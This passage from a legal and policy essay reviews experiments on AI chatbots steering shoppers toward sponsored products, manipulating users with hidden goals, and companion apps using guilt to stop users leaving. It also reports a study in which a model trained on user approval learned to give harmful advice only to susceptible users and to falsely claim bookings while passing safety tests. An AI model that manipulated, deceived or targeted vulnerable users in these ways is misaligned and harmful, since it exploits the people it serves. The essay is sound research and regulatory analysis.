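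At first, participants did not know that the model might receive this information. They rated conversations with sensing at 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for those without. Across all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). Sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on the seven-point opinion scale.

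If these results hold up, the effect is far larger than any that Hackenburg and colleagues found from tailoring to demographics. But the sample was tiny, and the version without sensing lacked both the measurements and the instruction to adapt. The model with sensing also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might persuade people better even if it had misread their feelings.

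Giving the model somebody else's heart rate would be a good way to test whether a person's own body signals make it more persuasive. If it remained just as persuasive, those signals would not explain the effect. Wei and colleagues had outside judges confirm that the signals and the instruction together changed the chatbot's replies, but they did not test whether the chatbot recognized emotions correctly.

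Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. The difference in persuasiveness ratings then fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the influence of sensing on opinions did not clearly weaken. Everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, so tiredness or practice could also explain the smaller difference in ratings.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments use different comparisons. Tailored messages look much more persuasive when compared with a human opponent or an ad written for the wrong personality than when compared with an ordinary message from the same model. Small experiments also produce erratic results. An effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found would be very hard to detect with 24 participants, or even 900.

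The kind of information probably matters too. A person's age and education may have little to do with why they support school uniforms. According to Yazan and colleagues, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring should work only on characteristics that people themselves consider important, and that personality and moral values are more promising than demographics. That is plausible, but Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models people's own explanations of their opinions and still found little benefit from tailoring.

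Tailoring based on what people confide in a chatbot may have different effects. None of these experiments had a model use a husband's death or a participant's inability to pay rent to sell that participant something, and an ethics committee would have good reason to object to one that did. The experiments therefore offer little reassurance about the cases in which exploitation would be most serious. They also don't show that grief or debt makes tailoring more effective, so regulators shouldn't assume that it does.

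Conversation also complicates the comparison, because even the supposedly untailored model learns about the person from each reply. A model writing a single message can tailor it only if it was given information beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured the value of having information in advance, on top of whatever the model learned by talking. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than static messages, and some of that advantage may come from adapting to what people say. If so, the full effect of tailoring is larger than 0.43 points, and a company could get much of the benefit without keeping a profile of anyone.

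A rule that only stopped companies from using stored data might then leave chatbots with much of their persuasive power. Utah's rule for therapy chatbots suits conversations better, because it covers what the user has just written.

Results also depend on what researchers measure. People readily say that an ad suits them, but they are slower to change their opinions and may not change what they do. Matz and colleagues found an effect on ratings but not on willingness to pay in their strictest test, and Yazan and colleagues found effects on confidence but not on decisions. But an opinion on immigration may be harder to change than a choice between two unfamiliar mattresses. The e-book experiments, in which a chatbot steered many people toward sponsored titles, suggest that purchases can be easy to influence even when opinions are not.

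An average can also hide differences between people. If a consoling tone persuades some customers to buy and drives an equal number away, its average effect is zero, but a chatbot that learns who responds well can use the tone only with them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something similar by having a model choose replies for each person. The gain was still small, though a company with millions of sales conversations might do better.

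Models have also changed since these experiments, most of which used GPT-4.5 or older. The most recent model tested was GPT-5.4. A better model might notice a customer's hesitation and respond to it more skillfully. But it would also write better untailored messages, so the added effect of tailoring may not grow as models improve.

Finally, nearly all of these experiments fixed in advance what the model would argue for, and when. A political chatbot defended an assigned position, and an ad promoted an iPhone. A shop's chatbot, by contrast, can choose a different product for each customer or wait for a better moment to suggest one. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people followed AI advice more often, in two tasks out of three, when its explanations matched their own criteria for the decision. In another study, an assistant that imitated people's way of speaking had less influence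 on them. Changing what a chatbot offers may therefore be more effective than changing how it talks.

The memorial shop uses this kind of tactic, because its chatbot describes the package the same way to everyone and changes only the timing. Results about demographics or personality can't show how well the timing works. The shop could test it by having the chatbot make the offer at a random point in the conversation to half of its bereaved customers, then comparing what the two groups buy and how many people in each later ask for a refund.

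## Experiments on purchases, money decisions and disclosure

Researchers have tested steering toward sponsored products more directly than they have tested the kind of timing the memorial shop uses. The e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues are the closest to real shopping, because participants believed they would receive the book they chose.

### Choosing an e-book

The 2,012 participants were Americans who read e-books at least once a week. They chose from 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Each time a chatbot searched the catalog, it received the five closest matches, one of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored. Someone who picked at random would therefore choose a sponsored book 20% of the time.

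Salvi and colleagues compared five versions of the shop. The table also shows how many people noticed any bias, and how many kept their book when offered a dollar instead, before and after the researchers explained the experiment.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
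| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot produced only a small increase, which could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 percentage points. All five models tested, which came from different companies, could steer people. Their success rates ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, though no difference between any two models was statistically significant. A shop may therefore be able to steer customers by giving an ordinary model a few sentences of instructions, without training a special one.

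The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the warning and labels may have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The researchers also tested the labeled version two weeks after the unlabeled one, with new participants, so the two groups may have differed.

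The chatbot persuaded about a third fewer people when it hid the promotion, but still far more than the search page did. A dishonest company therefore faces a trade-off between selling more and being harder to catch.

### What people noticed

Fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when the chatbot was openly enthusiastic about sponsored books. Those who did notice named the books they thought it was promoting, and on average 80% of these were sponsored.

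Salvi and colleagues combine these results into one detection score, which counts everyone who noticed nothing as zero. The score was 17.9% for the persuading chatbot, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% when the chatbot hid its purpose. It was about 3% for the two versions that only placed sponsored books first.

In the labeled version, 60% of people said they had not noticed "any bias" in the recommendations, even though the researchers had warned them about it. Some may reasonably have said no after reading the labels because they thought of the sponsored books as ordinary advertising. The figure for the unlabeled chatbot is more troubling, because those participants could learn that the chatbot was trying to sell them books only by noticing the bias themselves.

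### A dollar or the book

The dollar offer was meant to show whether people valued the books they had chosen. About two-thirds took the dollar instead of the book, although the average book cost more than $7. In a pilot that offered two dollars, nearly everyone took the money. People whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as people who had used the search page, and were about as confident that the book suited them.

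The researchers conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. They may be right, but the design made it easy for people to be satisfied. Sponsored books were a random selection from the catalog's closest matches, so on average they were about as suitable as the others. A real advertiser may pay to promote a product because it is overpriced or sells badly. People also put a low value on their books, so they had little reason to resist and may have been easy to steer.

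The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after talking to the persuading chatbot, 26 (about one in six) now took the money, while five people switched from the money to the book. Some of the 26 had not chosen a sponsored book and may simply have disliked the experience.

The fall was almost the same with labels (5.0 points) as without them (5.2). If the labels had already told people everything they cared about, the later explanation should have made less difference. The researchers discovered only after collecting the data that they could not deliver the e-books, so the problem did not affect anyone's choice. They paid participants the retail price instead.

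### Superlatives and faint praise

Salvi and colleagues also analyzed what the chatbots wrote in the 1,207 conversations where they had instructions to persuade. When those instructions did not include secrecy or labels, the chatbots gave sponsored books superlatives and emotional praise 96 percentage points more often than other books. Much of this was puffery in the legal sense. It was not associated with success, but nearly every sponsored book received it, so the researchers had too few conversations without it to tell whether it works.

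Three other techniques were associated with people choosing sponsored books more often. The strongest was hedging about the alternatives, for instance by adding that a novel was well written but slow. If a chatbot hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one, the person was about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than if it treated both kinds alike. The difference was 19 points for describing the alternatives flatly and 12 points for connecting sponsored books to the person's stated tastes.

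These are correlations, because the researchers didn't control when the chatbots used each technique. A reader who talked at length about her favorite authors would have given the chatbot more to personalize, and might have been easier to persuade anyway. When the researchers also accounted for the length and style of the descriptions, all three associations weakened and narrowly missed statistical significance.

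The results still suggest that the long legal debate about boasts may not address much of what a sales chatbot does. Suppose a chatbot calls its sponsor's mattress "a dream" and describes a better one as "a medium-firm foam mattress." The praise is puffery and the description is accurate, but a customer may conclude that the chatbot compared the two and found nothing good to say about the better one. An American regulator could call this a misleading omission, but couldn't prove it by pointing to any single sentence.

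A better method would be to copy the experiment. The software assigned sponsorship at random, so the researchers could attribute the difference in treatment to sponsorship rather than to the books. A shop could similarly have its chatbot describe each mattress twice, once as sponsored and once as unsponsored. If the warnings about overheating disappear whenever the manufacturer pays, the shop has a problem even if every warning the chatbot gives is true.

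Some of the chatbots' claims would be easier to challenge. The chatbots often said that critics had praised a sponsored book when the catalog mentioned no such praise. "Critics loved it" is a statement of fact, so the shop would need evidence for it. The chatbots rarely made claims that the catalog clearly contradicted.

### Hidden goals in policy, finance and health

A larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), covered more serious decisions. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements.

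A third of the participants read cards that favored one option. Another third talked to a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue for one option without deceiving anyone. For the rest, the researchers told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

Afterward, participants could donate part of their bonus to a campaign, stake extra money on their investment plan, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end. In the table, the first row for each subject covers only people who had initially leaned the other way.

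| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots were most persuasive about investments. On health, the chatbot without manipulative tactics did no better than the cards. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made its responses dull, and participants found them more repetitive on health. The health cards also looked like customer reviews, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' arguments on the investment cards.

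The differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. More people staked money after talking to a chatbot about investments, but they were backing their own final plan, whichever fund the chatbot had favored. This suggests the conversation made them more confident, not that they followed the chatbot's advice. Since both the chatbot and the cards were one-sided, the study can't show how people would have decided with impartial advice.

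Akbulut and colleagues then counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a hidden goal. Yet the two changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success in changing minds, while disparaging a group of people or casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more. Perhaps chatbots appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

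Conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity provide similar evidence. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used language models to classify the tactics in 1,017 of them. The choice of tactic explained very little about who gave, but donations were about 23 percentage points less common when the persuader used guilt.

Manipulative tactics can work. In the health experiment, the chatbot told to use them changed 55% of opposing views, while the other chatbot changed 41%. Google DeepMind counted the tactics with a language model, which agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples. Still, the number of tactics in a transcript is a poor measure of how much a chatbot influences people.

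An inspector who enforces the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques by searching a shop's chat logs for guilt-tripping and false urgency might clear a chatbot that is just as persuasive in a pleasant, reasonable tone. The inspector would learn more by reading the chatbot's instructions and comparing what customers choose with and without them.

### When the advice makes people worse off

It is hard to say that anyone in these experiments made a mistake, because a cautious investor may have good reasons to move into a risky fund and a reader can enjoy a sponsored novel. To test for harm, researchers need to give participants a choice that has a wrong answer.

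Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed one. Participants chose between two providers of the same virtual index fund. Each provider charged a commission β on every payment into the fund and kept a share α of the final balance. If someone pays in an amount x each period, the final payout is:

(x − β) × (1 − α) × G

G depends only on the market, so it is the same for both providers. Suppose provider A charges a $1 commission on each payment and keeps 10% of the final balance, while provider B charges $5 and keeps 2%. For someone who pays in $100 each time, A pays out 99 × 0.90 × G = 89.1G dollars per payment, and B pays out 95 × 0.98 × G = 93.1G dollars. B therefore pays out about 4.5% more, whether the market rises or falls. For someone who pays in only $20 each time, A is better. The right choice can be calculated and doesn't depend on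 taste, but few people will see it at a glance.

A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini then promoted one of the providers, chosen at random. Compared with people who received no advice, the share who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Ordinary people who earned a commission for giving advice also misled investors, but less often.

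In another version, the researchers presented the chatbot as belonging to the investor's bank and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. The chatbot was about as persuasive as before. This result is more worrying than the one for labeled e-books because people followed the chatbot's advice and chose a product that was certain to leave them with less money.

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with shopping. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), about half of the 233 participants made imaginary purchases, while the rest dealt with emotional problems. The shoppers chose from four options, three of which were harmful, such as a product that was excessive for their needs. When a chatbot secretly promoted a harmful option, people switched to a harmful choice in about 60% of cases. For a neutral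 assistant, the article gives two figures, 28% and 36%.

Adding established psychological tactics to the chatbot did not increase harmful purchase choices, but it made more participants suspicious. Unprompted, 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot had only the secret goal. Most people in both groups still called the chatbot helpful. A company that wanted to exploit its customers might therefore do better without the tactics a regulator would most easily recognize.

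### Whether disclosure is enough

A label can be useful even if it doesn't change people's choices, because a reader may learn from it that a publisher paid for a recommendation and still want the book. The e-book experiments can't distinguish readers who made an informed choice from those who ignored the label, since a sponsored book was usually as good as any other. The fund experiment is better evidence against disclosure, because nobody had a good reason to prefer the worse provider.

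A customer can know that a bank has an interest and still not know which fund is better or how to compare the fees. She may assume that any bank would recommend its own products and that the advice is sound anyway. A more useful disclosure might identify the cheaper alternative and show how much she would lose by rejecting it, but none of these experiments tested that.

Some evidence also suggests that disclosure changes behavior. In *How Sponsored Content Affects Consumer Decisions in AI Powered Retail*, a study by the Nuremberg market research institute NIM, adding sponsored recommendations made people trust a shopping assistant less and follow its advice less often. If that is typical, honest companies will lose some sales by labeling their sponsored recommendations, and others will be tempted to leave theirs unlabeled.

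Labels are still worth requiring because they let customers who care about sponsorship act on it and give regulators a clear rule to enforce. Under the FTC's policy on disguised advertisements, hiding a sponsorship can itself be deceptive. But a label should not be a defense to every complaint about steering. The fund experiment suggests that many customers who knew about the conflict of interest would still not avoid the loss.

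Separating advertising from advice looks more promising. When the chatbot in the e-book experiments listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, it barely affected what people chose. ChatGPT goes further by keeping ads out of its answers. The experiments did not test this separation, and a company could still weaken it by letting the answer lead up to the ad. But it keeps the chatbot from talking down the alternatives, which may matter more than whether it praises the sponsor.

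### Longer relationships and larger purchases

All of these experiments were short. The e-book study took a median of 11 minutes, including surveys, and nobody came back to the same chatbot a week later. One session can't show how a year of talking to a companion app affects a user's trust in its recommendations. The user may trust them much more, or may have learned to ignore them, as people learned to ignore banner ads.

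The stakes were also low. Nobody in the e-book experiments spent their own money, and the researchers had asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone about to spend $900 on a memorial package has more reason to compare prices or ask a relative, so the chatbot might steer fewer people, but each of them would lose far more than a reader who gets a mediocre novel.

The experiments justify suspicion of paid recommendations, but measuring how much damage such recommendations do in a real shop would require that shop's sales and refund records.

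## Which users are persuaded most

A sales tactic that has hardly any effect on the average customer could still seriously harm the few people it affects strongly. The law gives special protection to children, older people and others it considers vulnerable, so it matters whether chatbots influence these groups more than everyone else.

### How an average can hide a few people

Imagine an online shop that sells photo albums and has 10,000 visitors, 200 of whom have recently lost someone close to them. Its chatbot starts telling everyone that memories fade faster than people expect. Many bereaved visitors buy an album as a result, while a few of the others find the remark gloomy and leave.

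| Visitors | Buyers without the remark | Buyers with the remark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 bereaved | 10 (5%) | 70 (35%) |
| 9,800 others | 490 (5%) | 441 (4.5%) |
| All 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 511 (5.11%) |

The average effect is each group's share of the visitors multiplied by the effect on that group:

0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × (−0.5) = 0.11 percentage points

An experiment that showed the remark to 1,000 visitors and withheld it from another 1,000 would almost certainly miss this effect. Each group would include only about 20 bereaved people, and chance often produces a difference of a full percentage point between the groups. If the researchers instead recruited 200 bereaved people for each group, they could expect about 70 buyers in one and 10 in the other, which would be easy to detect.

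A court that considered only the average visitor would conclude that the remark was harmless, but one that took the perspective of the bereaved would find that it changed nearly a third of their decisions. A regulator needs results for the group in question, because a company could truthfully report an average effect close to zero without revealing the effect on that group.

The same caution applies to the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalization added 0.43 points on average. Personalization would produce that average if it moved everyone by 0.43 points, or if it moved 1% of people by 43 points and nobody else. The second pattern is unlikely, but the average alone can't rule it out.

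### Age, education and trust in AI

The evidence on older people is mixed. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 people in Japan aged 65 to 83 with 56 students aged 19 to 28. Everyone considered two moral dilemmas. In one, they could save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it would kill one person. In the other, they would have to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. After answering, they read aloud an argument by ChatGPT for the opposite answer.

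In the switch dilemma, 39% of the older adults and 23% of the students reversed their answer. In the footbridge dilemma, 41% and 32% did. Across both dilemmas, the age difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although the older adults moved significantly further along the answer scale in the switch dilemma. The researchers estimated that their rather small study could reliably detect only odds ratios of about 3.45 or higher, and the odds ratio in the switch dilemma was about 2.1.

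Even if the difference is real, age may not be the cause. Only 12% of the older adults had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the students, so the older adults may have been impressed by something new. Those who changed their minds also did not necessarily make a mistake, since the dilemmas have no correct answer.

Older adults who reversed their answer in the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who did not. There was no such difference in the switch dilemma. The footbridge result fits Denburg's experiment with deceptive ads, in which only the older people who had done badly at a card game were easier to mislead. But nobody in the Japanese study had a history of dementia, so it provides little evidence about the older people a regulator would worry about most.

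*When AI Persuades* (2026), a study of misleading AI explanations, reports the opposite pattern for age. Older participants were less susceptible and relied more on what they already knew. People with graduate degrees were also more resistant, while those with less formal education lowered their trust only slightly when the explanations were misleading. The two studies may not conflict, because experience can help someone recognize a bad explanation but is less help with a moral dilemma that has no right answer.

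Trust in AI doesn't reliably predict who will be persuaded either. It made people more susceptible in *When AI Persuades*, but it did not predict who changed their minds in Japan. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), neither trust in AI nor self-reported knowledge of it predicted who was persuaded. That study tested a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people played the part of a language model in training, and the lesson made them harder to persuade overall. A company couldn't identify its vulnerable customers with a quiz about AI, though a short lesson might protect some of them.

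Tamura and colleagues found that people's views of the particular decision better predicted who would be persuaded. People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their answer. In the switch dilemma, people who had felt less confident were also more likely to do so. If this is also true of shopping, a chatbot can learn more about how easily it could persuade a customer from her message that she has no idea which mattress to buy than from her date of birth.

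The large experiments on purchases and money could in principle have compared such groups. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, 129 of the 2,012 participants were 65 or older, and the researchers also recorded education and attitudes to AI. But they analyzed differences between language models rather than types of customer. Each version of the shop had only about 26 older people, so the margin of error for that group would have been around 19 percentage points, and the researchers could have missed even a substantial age difference.

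Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. In the health and policy experiments, for example, participants in India were more likely to commit money, even though fewer of them became more convinced of their original view. But the researchers combined the different versions of each experiment for this comparison, so some of the difference may reflect how willing people in each country are to donate or try a supplement, whatever a chatbot tells them.

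### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps are a more direct test of emotional pressure. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, never used it, so a companion app doesn't have to manipulate its users.

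The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and had to say goodbye. After the companion replied, they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, other people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
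| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer, but enjoyment was not the reason. The hint about one more thing kept people largely because they were curious. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to write back, though openly negative replies were a minority in every case, even when the companion pretended to grab the user's arm (33%). The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, and some reassured the companion.

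The hint was the most effective tactic and carried the least risk for the company. People recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them significantly more inclined to quit the app. A regulator who relied on complaints would probably hear about the grabbed arm long before hearing about the hint.

These results also suggest that the tactics affected some people far more than others. The standard deviation of the extra time, a measure of how much people differed, was 32 seconds after a neutral goodbye and 125 seconds after the companion pretended to grab the user's arm. If the arm-grabbing reply had kept everyone in the chat for the same additional time, the standard deviation would have stayed at about 32 seconds. Some people evidently stayed much longer than the average of 63 seconds, but the published results don't show who they were.

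De Freitas and colleagues did not compare lonely participants with others, so their study doesn't show whether lonely people are more easily persuaded. All the participants were talking to a companion they had just met. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it requires little prior attachment. Guilt had no detectable effect in these short chats, though it might after a year of nightly conversations.

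In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described AI companions that claimed to need them, made their love conditional on the user's attention, or warned that friends and family would not understand. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Some users felt responsible for their companion's well-being. The interviews can't establish how common such messages are or how much longer they keep people on an app.

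A regulator may not need to prove that lonely people are easier to keep on an app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which 90% of students who used a companion app were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. If most of a company's customers are lonely, its ordinary customer is lonely, and the target-audience rule already requires a court to take that person's perspective. But these users may also have the most to gain from the app, since earlier research by De Freitas found that companions can relieve loneliness. That is a good reason to restrict the goodbye messages rather than companionship in general.

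### Why children are missing from the experiments

The main experiments on chatbot persuasion recruited adults. De Freitas and colleagues call for research on adolescents, who make up a large share of companion-app users and may be easier to influence emotionally. For now, the strictest legal rules on selling to children are based mostly on common sense and older research about television.

Research ethics explains much of this. To test whether a chatbot can exploit children, researchers would have to find children who are easy to mislead and then try to mislead them. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, even with adults, and they leave the study of vulnerable people to future work. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. A child generally cannot agree to this without a parent's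 permission, and a parent who knows what the chatbot will do might warn the child.

The same problem affects research on grief, debt and dementia. Small stakes and a full explanation afterward reduce the risk, but they also make the experiment less like the situation the law is concerned with.

Regulators can avoid some of these difficulties by testing chatbots instead of children. They could create accounts for fictional ten-year-olds and copy the method De Freitas and colleagues used on the companion apps. This would be enough to enforce the European ban on urging children to ask their parents to buy something, though it would not measure how children respond.

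### How a model can find susceptible users by itself

Some experimental evidence supports Willis's argument that a profit-seeking system can deceive customers without anyone designing it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to win approval from users who were all simulated by other language models.

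In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling or smoking. It received notes about each user and a message, and wrote a reply. Another model then rated the reply as that user might. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of the replies as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

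Most of the simulated users preferred sound advice, but 2% approved when the AI therapist encouraged their harmful habit. At first, the model rarely did so. When it happened to slightly encourage one of the 2%, that user rated the reply highly, so training made such replies more common with similar users. Everyone else rated encouragement poorly, so it became rarer with them. After training, the model gave good advice to nearly all users and harmful advice to the few who rated it highly.

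A simplified calculation shows why the model had to tell users apart. If q is the chance that a user is susceptible, G is what a harmful reply gains in ratings from a susceptible user, and L is what it loses with anyone else, the harmful reply pays off when:

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If the gain from encouraging a susceptible user equals the loss from encouraging anyone else, encouraging a user is worthwhile only when the chance that they are susceptible is above 50%. When only 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone is therefore a bad strategy. But if something in a user's notes raises the chance to 90%, encouraging that user is worthwhile.

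A model can identify susceptible users by a trait that has no obvious link to weakness. In one version of the experiment, half of the users were susceptible, and the only sign of it was their favorite color. The model learned that users who liked red would reward harmful replies, and learned it faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model behave more cautiously. A company that deleted age, illness and bereavement from its customer profiles might therefore still have a chatbot that targets vulnerable people through some harmless-looking detail.

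Deleting the profiles altogether may not be enough either. When all users began with identical messages and no distinguishing notes, the model had to infer from the conversation who was susceptible. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users, so a model that is bad at identifying vulnerable people can also harm others by mistake.

Standard safety tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same on them as before, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues it had learned to respond to. Adding safety examples to the training improved its scores on such tests but did little to stop the harmful advice.

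Filtering out harmful conversations before training worked better, but could have side effects. In another setting, the model had learned to falsely tell users it had booked a ticket when the booking system failed. With the filter, it stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognize as manipulation.

The study had no real people in it, so it can't show how many would reward harmful advice, or how often commercial chatbots learn to exploit them. The model was also trained on approval rather than sales, but a shop that trained its chatbot to sell would create a similar incentive. In the photo-album example, using the remark with everyone produced 11 extra sales. If the chatbot learned to use the remark only with bereaved customers, it would make 60 extra sales.

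Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies from training conversations instead of relying on average test scores. The album shop could start with the conversations that led to the most surprising purchases, such as one in which a customer asked about delivery times and ended up buying three albums. It could then rerun them, changing one detail at a time, to find out what prompted the sales pitch.

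## Applying the rules to six sample conversations

By rerunning its conversations, the album shop could learn what prompted a sales pitch, but not whether the pitch was lawful. That can depend on small details, whose effect is easiest to see when the product stays the same and one fact changes at a time.

Suppose an online health shop sells its own memory supplement for $39 a month. The capsules are safe. In one small trial, healthy adults who took them remembered slightly more words from a list, but nobody has tested them on people with memory disorders. The shop also stocks a rival brand with the same ingredients for $15. An AI assistant answers customers' questions and takes orders. The table gives the likely result of six conversations, assuming a regulator can prove what happened.

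| Conversation | Puffery | Target-audience rule | American unfairness | European law | Deciding fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A boast for everyone | Probably protected | Judged by people worried about their memory | No case | Probably lawful | Whether the boast promises a better memory |
| 2. The same boast in the user's style | Probably protected | Same result, even for an audience of one | No case | Probably lawful | Whether the new wording adds a claim |
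| 3. "Nothing will work better for you" | Not protected | Judged by people who asked for advice | Possible, but deception is easier to prove | Misleading | What evidence supports "for you" |
| 4. A pitch after a diagnosis | Little help | Judged by people with the diagnosis | Disputed | Probably unfair, though pressure is disputed | Whether the diagnosis triggered the pitch |
| 5. A companion that will be sad | No help | Judged by children | Strong case | Unlawful | Whether the company knew or should have known the user was a child |
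| 6. True statements that undersell rivals | Covers the praise, not the omissions | Judged by the shop's ordinary customers | Disputed | Possibly a misleading omission | Whether customers expect a fair comparison |

### The same boast, plain and restyled

The assistant greets every visitor by calling the capsules "the smartest part of your morning." This would be puffery on a packet of coffee, but the capsules are a memory supplement, so a visitor could take "smartest" as either a joke or a promise.

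The case against Prevagen, a real memory supplement, shows how close the shop comes to exceeding permitted exaggeration. The FTC and New York's attorney general sued its maker, Quincy Bioscience, in 2017. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), a jury found that eight of the company's statements lacked scientific support but that only two were materially misleading under New York law. The court banned all eight nationwide. They included promises of "a sharper mind" and "clearer thinking," which are hardly more precise than the shop's slogan but do describe an effect on the customer's mind. Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court heard arguments in February 2026 on whether the ban was too broad.

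The audience also makes the slogan riskier. When the court ruled, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said that Quincy's claims had misled "Americans concerned about memory loss." People with that concern are the shop's ordinary customers, so the slogan's audience is not the general public, even if the shop shows it to everyone.

The FTC is also more hesitant to sue over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily evaluate, because their sellers depend on repeat business. Coffee fits that description, but a customer who takes memory capsules and forgets fewer names this month can't tell whether they helped. European food law also requires authorization for health claims about supplements, so a promise of better memory could be unlawful in Europe regardless of how customers understood it.

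Now suppose the assistant adapts the slogan to each user's style. A football fan reads that the capsules are "man of the match at breakfast," while someone who writes curt messages gets "Smart start. One capsule." Even if a court applied the single-person benchmark, the result would probably be the same, because the slogan is still a joke when it is written in the customer's preferred style.

The result changes if the style adds a claim. The assistant might tell a customer who likes statistics that the capsules make her morning "40% smarter." It has only restyled the boast, but she may reasonably assume that somebody measured the 40%.

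### "Nothing will work better for you"

A 58-year-old woman writes that she keeps forgetting names and asks what she should take. The assistant recommends the shop's capsules and adds, "Nothing will work better for you."

When a message has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. The customer will reasonably understand the claim that nothing works better than this supplement to mean that the capsules work and that they suit her. The shop therefore can't defend the claim by arguing that it is literally true if no supplement helps people remember names.

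In *J.B. Williams* (1965), a case about a tiredness remedy, the FTC considered it material that the product helped only the small minority of people whose tiredness came from iron deficiency. The woman's forgetfulness may likewise come from bad sleep or another medicine, but the assistant asked about neither.

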